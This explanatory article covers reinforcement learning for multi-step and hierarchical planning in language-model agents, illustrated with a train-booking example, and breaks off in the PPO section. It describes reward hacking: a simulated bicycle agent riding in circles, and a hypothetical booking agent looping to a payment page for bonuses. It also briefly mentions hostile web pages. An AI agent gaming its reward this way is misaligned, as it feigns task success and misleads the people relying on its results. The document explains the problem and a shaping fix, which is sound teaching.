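# Reinforcement learning for multi-step and hierarchical plans in AI agents, and what it means for safety

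## What is reinforcement learning, and how does it differ from learning from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. The system tries something and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and training changes the system so that it gets high rewards more often. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as its distinguishing features. Nobody tells the learner which action was right, and the reward for an action may arrive long after it. For decades the field's best-known results were in games and control problems, such as Gerry Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon. Developers now use the same methods to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, as agents that choose an action, receive its result and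 choose again.

### The loop of agent and environment

An agent might have to use a website to buy the cheapest single ticket from Leeds to York on Friday, for a train that arrives before ten in the morning. The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the browser, the railway's servers and the program that scores the result.

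At each time step $t$ the agent receives the state $S_t$, which is the current situation of the environment, and picks an action $A_t$: a click, some typing, or the decision to stop. One step later the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A complete run makes up a trajectory:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \ldots$$

Suppose every reward before the last is 0. At the end of the run, a grader, the program that scores the run, checks the booking records and gives a final reward of 1 if the right ticket is there and 0 otherwise.

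Sutton and Barto define the boundary between agent and environment by what the agent can control. Anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including the computation of reward, even if the agent fully knows how that computation works. The theory assumes that the agent cannot change this computation at will, which may or may not be true of a particular grader on a particular machine.

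The formal version of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and one function that describes how the environment responds:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s', R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s, A_{t-1} = a\}$$

The function gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Nothing earlier than $s$ and $a$ enters the formula. Sutton and Barto treat this, the Markov property, as a requirement on the state and not on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A screenshot of the payment page does not meet this requirement if it leaves out the travel date, because whether paying now earns the reward depends on the date the agent chose three pages earlier.

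### Return, policy and value

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct booking in six actions has a return of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ from the start, and one in ten actions has a return of 0.39. With $\gamma = 1$, both have a return of 1. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. It stops improving because a slow escape has the same return as a quick one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite for tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

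The use of the return rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They warn that a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may find ways to take pieces but lose the game.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model the policy is the model itself, with its weights. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there if the agent goes on following that policy:

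$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The action value, written $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same expectation when the agent's first action is fixed as $a$ and the policy picks every action after it.

If the present policy completes nine bookings in ten from a correctly filled payment page, that state has a value of 0.9 (without discounting). The payment page for a Saturday ticket has a value near 0, although it looks almost the same. Values at neighbouring steps constrain each other, which Sutton and Barto express in the Bellman equation:

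$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the agent's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. Most textbook planning methods build on this equation, including those that use options, which are courses of action lasting several steps.

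### When the agent receives only part of the state

An agent using a real website never sees the site's full state. The number of cheap seats left and the two minutes before a fare expires both affect what happens next, but the agent sees only a page. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this by giving the agent only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ of the world's state $s_t$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, defines the training of language-model agents in these terms. Such an agent has to rely on its record of earlier observations and actions, which for a language model is the text in its input.

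A small example in Sutton and Barto shows how hidden state can hurt an agent's performance. A corridor has three squares before the exit, and each step gives a reward of −1. The controls are reversed in the middle square, and the agent cannot tell the squares apart. A policy that goes right 95% of the time scores worse than −44 on average, and one that goes left 95% of the time scores worse than −82. The best policy for an agent without memory is partly random, going right with a probability of about 0.59, and it scores −11.6. An agent that kept track of its moves could get out in three steps.

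### REINFORCE: making the better runs more likely

Training has to turn the number at the end of a run into a change in the policy's weights, $\theta$. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi_\theta$, training should move $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. But $J$ depends on the website as well as on the policy, and nobody has a formula for how the website responds.

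The way round this starts from the probability of a trajectory $\tau$. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it, this is the chance of the starting state times every choice of the policy times every response of the environment:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The expected return is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all trajectories. Its gradient contains $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$, which equals $p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, so the gradient is itself an average over runs that the policy produces:

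$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\,G(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum of separate terms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the resulting gradient into a policy part and a dynamics part. The dynamics part is zero, because the website's responses to a given click do not contain $\theta$. What remains is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

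Every quantity in this expression is available once the agent has finished its run and the grader has scored it. If the agent observes only part of the state, its record of observations replaces $s_t$ and the derivation still holds. This method is called REINFORCE, and Ronald Williams published it in 1992. Its weakness is high variance, meaning that estimates from a handful of runs scatter widely around the true gradient, which makes learning slow.

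The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from each return. With $N$ sampled runs and a step size $\alpha$, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (G_i - b) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The simplest baseline is the mean reward, which *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) uses as its example. If the agent tries to book the Leeds ticket four times and succeeds only once, the returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. The update then raises the probability of every action in the successful run with weight 0.75 and lowers the probability of every action in the failed runs with weight 0.25.

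This update is crude because it can penalize correct actions. If the agent types both stations correctly but then picks Saturday, the run fails, and the update lowers the probability of the correct typing along with that of the error. Over many runs, correct typing appears more often among the successes than among the failures, so the updates raise its probability overall. REINFORCE relies only on this averaging for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame.

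Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the baseline's expected contribution is $b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. A mean that includes the run under comparison does depend slightly on the action, but this only multiplies the expected step by $(N-1)/N$ and does not change its direction.

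A baseline can speed up learning considerably. If the grader gave 11 for a success and 10 for a failure, REINFORCE without a baseline would push up every action in every run, and learning would depend on the small difference between the pushes. In Sutton and Barto's corridor, the version with a baseline learned much faster and could use a step size sixteen times as large as the best one for the plain version. An average over all tasks is still a rough baseline, because some journeys are easier to book than others. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the expected reward for the particular prompt, which is the value function, as the ideal baseline. Group-relative training estimates it from several runs at the same task.

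### Exploration

REINFORCE can only strengthen actions that the agent has tried. The agent has to try new actions to find out whether they work better, but doing so may give up reward it could have had from the best action it knows. Sutton and Barto measured this trade-off on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, noisy rewards and 1,000 choices per problem. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, settled at a reward of about 1 per choice when about 1.55 was possible. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of that action were disappointing and it never tried it again. A learner that picked at random one time in ten did better in the long run, but it never chose the best action more than 91% of the time because it kept picking at random even after it had found that action.

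A language model explores by sampling each action from the probabilities it assigns. It therefore makes an unlikely click now and then, and training can use what follows to update the model. To preserve this exploration, Sutton and Barto generally require that no action's probability reach 0 or 1.

Sampling helps only if the policy sometimes succeeds. When all four booking attempts fail, every return equals the average, and the update is zero. A policy that chose at random among twenty clickable elements on each of six pages would find a given correct sequence once in 64 million attempts, on average. Agents for real websites therefore start from a base model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. A different kind of training has already led it to give sensible clicks a fair probability.

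### What a fixed dataset gives

In pretraining, a language model goes through text from the web, and its weights change so that each next token, a word or piece of a word, becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues class this as behaviour cloning, the imitation of a static dataset. The model that comes out continues text and, by default, does not follow instructions. Lambert gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same principle to demonstrations, pairs of a prompt and a good response. Either way, training maximises

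$$\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that exists before training begins.

The gradient of this sum is built from $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, as in REINFORCE. In supervised fine-tuning, someone else supplied the response $y$, and every example contributes with full weight to making its response more likely. In REINFORCE, the current policy produced $y$, and the term is multiplied by the return, whose sign determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely. Sutton and Barto call supervised feedback instructive because it gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. They call feedback in reinforcement learning evaluative because it indicates how good the chosen action was, but not whether a better one existed.

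For the train ticket, pretraining would supply forum posts about cheap fares, timetables and the source code of booking pages. Much of this is useful, but none of it comes from the agent's own attempts to buy the ticket. Supervised fine-tuning would supply recordings of a clerk booking fifty journeys, pairing each page with the click that followed, and the model would learn to copy the clerk's clicks. If the clerk never picked the wrong Friday, no recording shows how to correct that mistake. Sutton and Barto see this as the general limit of learning from examples in interactive problems, since it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of all the situations the agent will meet. Reinforcement learning would supply the agent's own runs, including those in which it picked the wrong Friday. Each run would be scored 1 or 0, but the score would not identify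 the click that caused a failure.

A fixed dataset, such as the clerk's fifty journeys, stays the same however the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the agent trains on its own runs, so the data changes as its behavior does. Once it gets better at dates, it reaches the payment page more often, and the next batch of training data contains more payment pages and new ways to fail on them. The decisions it has to learn therefore keep changing, even when the task stays the same.

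### Chatbot training as a decision of one step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into chatbots, falls between these cases. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained its 2022 model InstructGPT. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples. They then used 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored higher. Such methods usually also subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model.

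The chatbot produces its own answers and gets an evaluation of them, as an agent does. But the prompts come from a fixed collection, and no answer affects which prompt comes next. Lambert notes that textbooks call a decision problem with this single-step structure a bandit. Zhang and colleagues set it beside agent training element by element. The ticket is an addition here:

| Element | Chatbot training from preferences | Agentic reinforcement learning | With the train ticket |
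|---|---|---|---|
| State | One prompt; the episode ends after the answer ($T = 1$) | Changing state $s_t$, with observations $o_t = O(s_t)$ ($T > 1$) | A question about booking, against a live sequence of pages |
| Action | Text | Text, plus tool calls and moves in the environment | Written advice, against clicks and a payment |
| Transition | Certain: the episode is over | $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | Nothing further happens, against a fare that may sell out |
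| Reward | One score $r(a)$ | Reward at the end, possibly also for steps | A rating of the advice, against a check of the booking |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\big]$ | Advice that rates well, against the right ticket |

The survey's column for chatbots also includes models that give one answer to a question and have a rule-based program check it, with no human preferences involved. The survey divides the columns by number of steps, regardless of where the reward comes from.

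Whether generating an answer counts as one step also depends partly on how one describes it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models the same kind of text generation as a decision process with many steps, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and each new token is an action. The transitions are deterministic, since each next state is the old text with one token added. Under either description, the model receives no outside input between the prompt and the end of the answer, whereas in the ticket task it receives some after every click. A conversation of several turns is more like the ticket task than the single answer, and Lambert allows that one can model it with a longer horizon because the user's next message may depend on what the model has just written.

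## How does the textbook theory plan over many steps and at several levels?

An agent trained with REINFORCE has to book the Saturday ticket before it can learn that a Saturday ticket earns no reward. An agent that could predict where each click leads might find such mistakes without making them. Sutton and Barto call this planning, which they define as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. The model can be anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action, and it is separate from the language model that serves as the policy.

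Some environment models give the probability of every possible outcome, while others only produce one sample outcome at a time. Samples are often much easier to get. For example, a few lines of code can simulate a throw of twelve dice, but working out the probability of every total takes more effort and leaves more room for mistakes.

Planning in Sutton and Barto's sense produces a policy rather than the list of steps that people usually call a plan. The agent therefore still has an action to take when a page fails to load or a fare sells out.

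### Dyna

Their main example is Dyna-Q, a small program that acts, learns an environment model and plans, all at the same time. It keeps two tables. One holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts as well as it can from then on. The other is the environment model, which simply records what happened the last time the agent took each action in each state. The program repeats six steps:

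1. Observe the current state $S$.
2. Choose an action $A$, usually the one with the highest estimate and now and then a random one.
3. Take the action and observe the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$.
4. Update the estimate: $Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)]$.
5. Record $R$ and $S'$ in the environment model as the result of taking $A$ in $S$.
6. Do the following $n$ times: pick at random a state the agent has visited and an action it has taken there, look up the recorded result, and apply the update from step 4 to it.

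The bracket in step 4 is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. Without steps 5 and 6, the program is Q-learning, a standard method that uses only real experience. Step 6 runs the same update on recorded results as if they had just happened again.

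Sutton and Barto tried this in a maze of 47 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Every version of the agent took about 1,700 steps to reach the goal the first time. After that, the version without planning needed about 25 attempts to get close to the best route. With five simulated updates per real step, the agent needed about five attempts, and with fifty it needed three.

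The difference arises because plain Q-learning carries value back by only one step per attempt. After the first success, only the last step before the goal has an estimate above zero. An agent learning a six-click booking this way would have to succeed six times before its first click had any value. Dyna-Q carries most of the value back through simulated updates between real steps, while the agent is still wandering near the start. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of planning, because some methods without an environment model carry value back over several steps at once. Dyna-Q also needs more computation in exchange for fewer attempts, since it makes fifty simulated updates after every real step.

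Many of those updates also change nothing, because they link two states whose values are both zero. A refinement called prioritized sweeping starts from any state whose value has just changed and works backward through the states that lead to it. In mazes it often found the best route five to ten times faster.

### When the environment model is wrong

Planning with a wrong environment model tends to produce a worse policy, and the agent usually discovers the error sooner when the model is too optimistic than when it is too pessimistic. In one maze, Sutton and Barto blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The agent walked into the barrier, earned no reward for a while, and eventually found the new opening. In another maze, they left the old route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. The agent never used it. Its environment model contained no shortcut, so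 more planning made the agent less likely to explore and find it.

Similarly, a booking agent with an outdated model of a railway's website would soon discover that a button had gone, but might never discover a new page with cheaper fares.

Sutton and Barto's remedy is a variant called Dyna-Q+, which adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the simulated reward of any action that the agent has not tried for $\tau$ steps, where $\kappa$ is a small constant. This agent did find the shortcut, but it keeps using steps to test parts of the environment that have not changed.

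### Options and their models

Dyna-Q plans one action at a time, which works in a small maze but is impractical for planning a flight across a continent, where each action would be a muscle movement. Sutton and Barto therefore let the agent plan with options as well as single actions. An option $\omega$ has a policy $\pi_\omega$, which picks the actions while the option runs, and a function $\gamma_\omega(s)$, which gives the probability that the option continues when the agent arrives in state $s$. For the train ticket, one option might fill in the search form and stop when the list of trains appears. A single click is also an option, which always stops after one step. A hierarchical policy chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and then chooses again.

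The idea of options comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which defines them slightly differently from the book. In the paper, an option has a third part, the set of states in which it may start. A robot's option for docking with its charger might be available only when the charger is in sight, so nobody has to specify what it would do elsewhere. The paper also writes the stopping rule as a probability $\beta(s)$ of stopping, which equals $1 - \gamma_\omega(s)$ in the book's notation. Some of the paper's options can depend on everything that has happened since they began, which lets an option time out after a fixed number of steps. The book does not make the starting set part of the option, but it keeps a set $\Omega(s)$ of the options available in each state.

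To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict its consequences. The reward part of an option's model is the discounted reward that the agent can expect while the option runs:

$$r(s,\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{\tau-1}R_\tau \mid S_0 = s,\ A_{0:\tau-1}\sim\pi_\omega,\ \tau\sim\gamma_\omega\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the step at which the option stops, which may vary from run to run, and $\gamma$ without a subscript is the ordinary discount factor. The transition part covers where the option ends and how long it takes to get there:

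$$p(s' \mid s,\omega) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr\{S_k = s',\ \tau = k \mid S_0 = s,\ A_{0:k-1}\sim\pi_\omega,\ \tau\sim\gamma_\omega\}$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, $p$ is not a probability, despite the notation. Each possible ending is weighted less the later it comes, so the terms add up to less than 1.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an option always takes three steps, with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and always ends in a state worth 10. The reward part is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$. The transition part is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The value of choosing the option is then

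$$0.81 + 0.729 \times 10 = 8.10$$

Working backward one step at a time gives the same value. The state before the last step is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, the one before it $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the first $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.10$. The option's model takes one calculation instead of three and doesn't need the values of the two intermediate states. The saving grows with the length of the option.

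The Bellman equation for a hierarchical policy has the same form as the one for single actions:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega(s)} \pi(\omega \mid s)\Big[r(s,\omega) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\omega)\,v_\pi(s')\Big]$$

The formula has no separate discount factor because $p$ already includes it. A planner can therefore evaluate single clicks and long options with the same formula and mix them freely.

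### What a short list of options gains and loses

Sutton and colleagues measured the gain in 1999 on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Each move had a one-in-three chance of going in a wrong direction. Each room had two ready-made options, one for walking to each of its doorways. The planner used value iteration, which repeatedly passes over all states and sets each state's value to the value of the best choice available there. With single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one square per pass. When the planner used the doorway options and the goal was in a doorway, correct values spread room by room, and two passes were enough to find an optimal policy for the whole grid.

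That goal suited the options unusually well. When the researchers put the goal in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, since none of them stops there. Planning with both doorway options and single moves came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth pass. With single moves alone, only squares within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

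Value iteration over a restricted set of options finds the best policy that those options allow, which may be worse than the best policy overall. Keeping every single-step action available removes this loss but gives the planner more choices to compare in each state. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others, who found that adding options can even slow planning down when the planner starts from values that are too high.

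An agent can recover part of the loss by switching options before they finish. In another of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed an open area using seven options, each heading straight for a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, and the best possible route took 425. The researchers then let the agent drop an option whenever switching was better than continuing, based on the values from planning. It cut the corners and arrived in 474 steps. They also proved that interrupting options this way never makes a policy worse, as long as the values are correct for the original policy. The interruptions take almost no extra computation because planning has already produced those values.

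### Where the options come from

In the four rooms, the researchers chose the doorways as subgoals. They showed that an agent could learn the options itself if it received a value of 1 for ending in the target doorway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. But they did not explain how an agent might find useful subgoals.

One common way to choose subgoals is to look for bottlenecks, which are states such as doorways that lie on many routes between different parts of the environment. The agent then learns the shortest path to each one. The option-critic architecture (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) needs no subgoals. It adjusts the weights of the options' policies and stopping rules along the gradient of the return on the main task. This objective doesn't require options to last long, so without a penalty for switching, they tend to shrink to single steps.

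Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that most methods for finding options ignore how planning will later use them. A planner benefits from an option only if the option is sometimes the best choice in some state. An option that runs up heavy losses on the way to a doorway will rarely be that. So they keep the rewards of the main task in the subtask and add a bonus for where the option stops. The option tries to maximise

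$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{j-1}R_j + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)\Big], \qquad z(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

where $K$ is the step at which the option stops and $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of a state on the main task. The feature $x_i$ marks the subgoal, and could be 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Its current weight in the value estimate is $w_i$, and $\bar w_i$ is a deliberately high weight that takes its place. The agent thus prepares an option for times when the doorway will be worth a lot. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would add nothing new.

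Their first test used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a field of squares on the direct route to the doorway that gave a reward of −1 per step. The shortest-path option went straight through the field, while the reward-respecting option went around it. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with single moves alone. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than with single moves alone, although it still found the best policy in the end.

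With a weight of 100, the bonus outweighed the losses in the field, so the option went straight through, like the shortest-path option. With a weight of 10, the option still gave planning an advantage. In a larger grid with four rooms and random moves, Sutton and colleagues report that models of reward-respecting options were much more likely to help planning than models of options from shortest paths or option-critic. The researchers designed these small grids themselves, and the field sits where ignoring reward does the most harm. Without the field, both kinds of option would take an equally short route from the start to the doorway.

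In two older designs, people set the levels by hand. One is feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1993. Managers set tasks for the level below, which earns reward for completing them even when they do not serve the overall goal. The lower level can therefore learn its job before the manager has learned to give good orders.

Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ starts from a tree of subtasks that a programmer writes, and splits the value of choosing subtask $a$ within task $i$ into two parts:

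$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward expected while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward expected afterwards, while the agent finishes $i$. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about $a$ in several tasks. But it optimises each subtask only for that subtask's own result, so it may leave a room by the nearest door even when the other door would shorten the whole trip.

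### Bonuses for subgoals

When reward comes only at the end of a long task, a designer may want to add rewards for reaching subgoals along the way. Sutton and Barto warn against this because, as in their chess example, the agent may collect those rewards without reaching the overall goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while moving towards the target and lost nothing while moving away. This was an early case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

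The booking agent could do the same. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.1 each time it reaches the payment page and 1 for a correct ticket, without discounting. Going to the payment page and back eleven times earns 1.1, which is more than the reward for the ticket.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 which bonuses are safe from this problem. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

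$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, the total bonus is $-\Phi(S_0)$. This depends only on the run's starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The three authors also proved that any bonus on transitions that does not have this form changes which policy is best in at least one environment.

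With a potential of 0.1 on the payment page and 0 elsewhere, the booking agent gains 0.1 when it arrives there and loses 0.1 when it goes back, so circling earns nothing. A correct booking still brings a total reward of 1, with 0.1 on arrival at the payment page and 0.9 at the end. The condition about endings matters in practice because if a time limit cuts off the run at the payment page and the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the agent keeps 0.1 for waiting there.

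Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a first guess at the value of each state, which learning then corrects. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that adding potential-based bonuses to the reward is equivalent to starting with such a guess. With either method, a good guess can speed up learning and a poor one can slow it down, but neither changes which policy is best.

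The bonus in a reward-respecting subtask carries a smaller risk because it affects only how the agent learns one option. The planner still evaluates that option by the rewards of the main task, so it can avoid using an option learned from a badly chosen bonus, provided that its environment model is accurate and single actions remain available.

### What was missing in 2018, and OaK

By 2018, planning had worked best where people could supply the environment model. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had the rules of the game built in and used 1,600 rounds of simulated play to choose each move. It won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody can write down the rules of a railway's website in the same way, so an agent would have to learn them.

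Sutton and Barto described how an agent could learn option models from experience, but judged that combining all the pieces was "beyond the current state of the art". The difficulty was mostly in function approximation, which replaces tables with a network or formula that generalises to states the agent has never seen. Dyna-Q's table works for 47 squares but not for web pages, which almost never repeat exactly. Only a few studies had used learned approximate models for planning, and even fewer had included options. People still chose the subtasks by hand.

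The work on reward-respecting subtasks was a partial answer. It follows a sequence that Sutton and colleagues call STOMP (subtask, option, model, planning). In their two-room test, the agent learned the option and its model by moving at random, and planning with that model was nearly optimal after about 20,000 steps of training. Someone still had to supply the features and choose the doorway feature for the subtask.

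In a 2025 lecture, Sutton proposed an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which the agent would do this too. It would construct new features from its experience, turn the promising ones into subtasks, and run each through the STOMP sequence. It could use the resulting options and models to construct further features, building up its own levels of abstraction. All parts of the system would keep learning for as long as the agent ran. Sutton presented OaK as a vision, not a working system. It depends on networks that can keep learning without losing what they learned before, and on a reliable way to generate useful features. He counted both among the unsolved problems.

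## How is a language model trained to use tools and websites?

To train a web agent today, researchers usually have a language model attempt a task from start to finish. A grader scores the run, and an algorithm derived from REINFORCE adjusts the model's weights. Most of these agents don't use the learned environment models or options described in reinforcement learning textbooks.

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early experiment in which a language model browsed the web to gather evidence for long answers. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe three later stages in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*. In 2022 and 2023, developers mostly explained the tools in the prompt without changing the model's weights, which was flexible but slow, and unreliable on long tasks. Developers then fine-tuned models on recordings of tool use. Since 2024, they have increasingly used reinforcement learning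 because of the limits of fixed recordings.

### One training cycle

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the full training cycle for a small agent that learns on live websites. The table below applies a similar cycle to the train ticket example and matches each stage to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

| Stage | With the train ticket | In the decision process |
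|---|---|---|
| Task | The training program picks the Leeds–York task and opens the railway's site | Starting state $s_0$ |
| Prompt | The model receives the instruction, a list of tools and the first page | First observation $o_0$ |
| Chain of thought | The model writes that the calendar shows Saturday and it needs Friday | Part of the action $a_t$, with no effect on the site |
| Tool call | The model writes a command to click on Friday | The part of $a_t$ that reaches the environment |
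| Observation | The browser returns a new screenshot and a note of what changed | New state $s_{t+1}$, of which the agent sees $o_{t+1}$ |
| Next turn | The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes again | The history $h_t$ replaces the hidden state |
| End of episode | The model calls a "done" tool or reaches the step limit | Horizon $T$ |
| Grading | A program checks the booking records | Reward, here only at the end |
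| Weight update | Training changes the probability of what the model wrote | A new policy $\pi_\theta$ |

A turn is one response from the model plus whatever comes back. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the response contains some reasoning and one or more calls to any of thirteen browser tools, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. So the model can click on the search box, type "York" and press Enter in a single turn.

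The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, is itself an action that changes nothing on the website but stays in the model's input and so affects every later turn. Thirty screenshots would not fit into that input, so Yang and colleagues keep only the latest one, along with all the earlier reasoning and the browser's short messages. When they trained an agent without its past reasoning, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Keeping a second screenshot made little difference to the score and increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. The written reasoning evidently serves as much of the agent's memory in a partially observable task.

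### Why the update skips text from tools

The record of a run contains text the model wrote and text from the website. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a program could compute $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ for all of it. However, the REINFORCE gradient includes this term only for the agent's choices, which are the text the model wrote.

Training programs therefore apply a mask. If $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of the record, the gradient becomes

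$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_j m_j\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})\Big]$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for everything else. Yang and colleagues do this, and so do Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

Without the mask, a successful booking would also train the model to write fares, station lists and cookie notices, and a failed booking would make the same text less likely, although the agent didn't write it. Subtracting a baseline would not cancel these errors, because the baseline drops out on average only for tokens that the policy sampled, and the railway's server produced these. A web page can also be much longer than the model's response, so the unwanted terms could outweigh the useful ones. In the worst case, the model might learn to write a plausible page of search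 results instead of calling the tool that fetches the real one.

Training does not teach the agent to produce the masked text, but the text remains in the model's input and influences what the agent does next. This is why hostile pages are a danger.

### PPO

Runs on websites are slow to collect, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the runs. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used way to handle this. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give its objective for each token as

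$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{context})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\text{token}\mid\text{context})}$$

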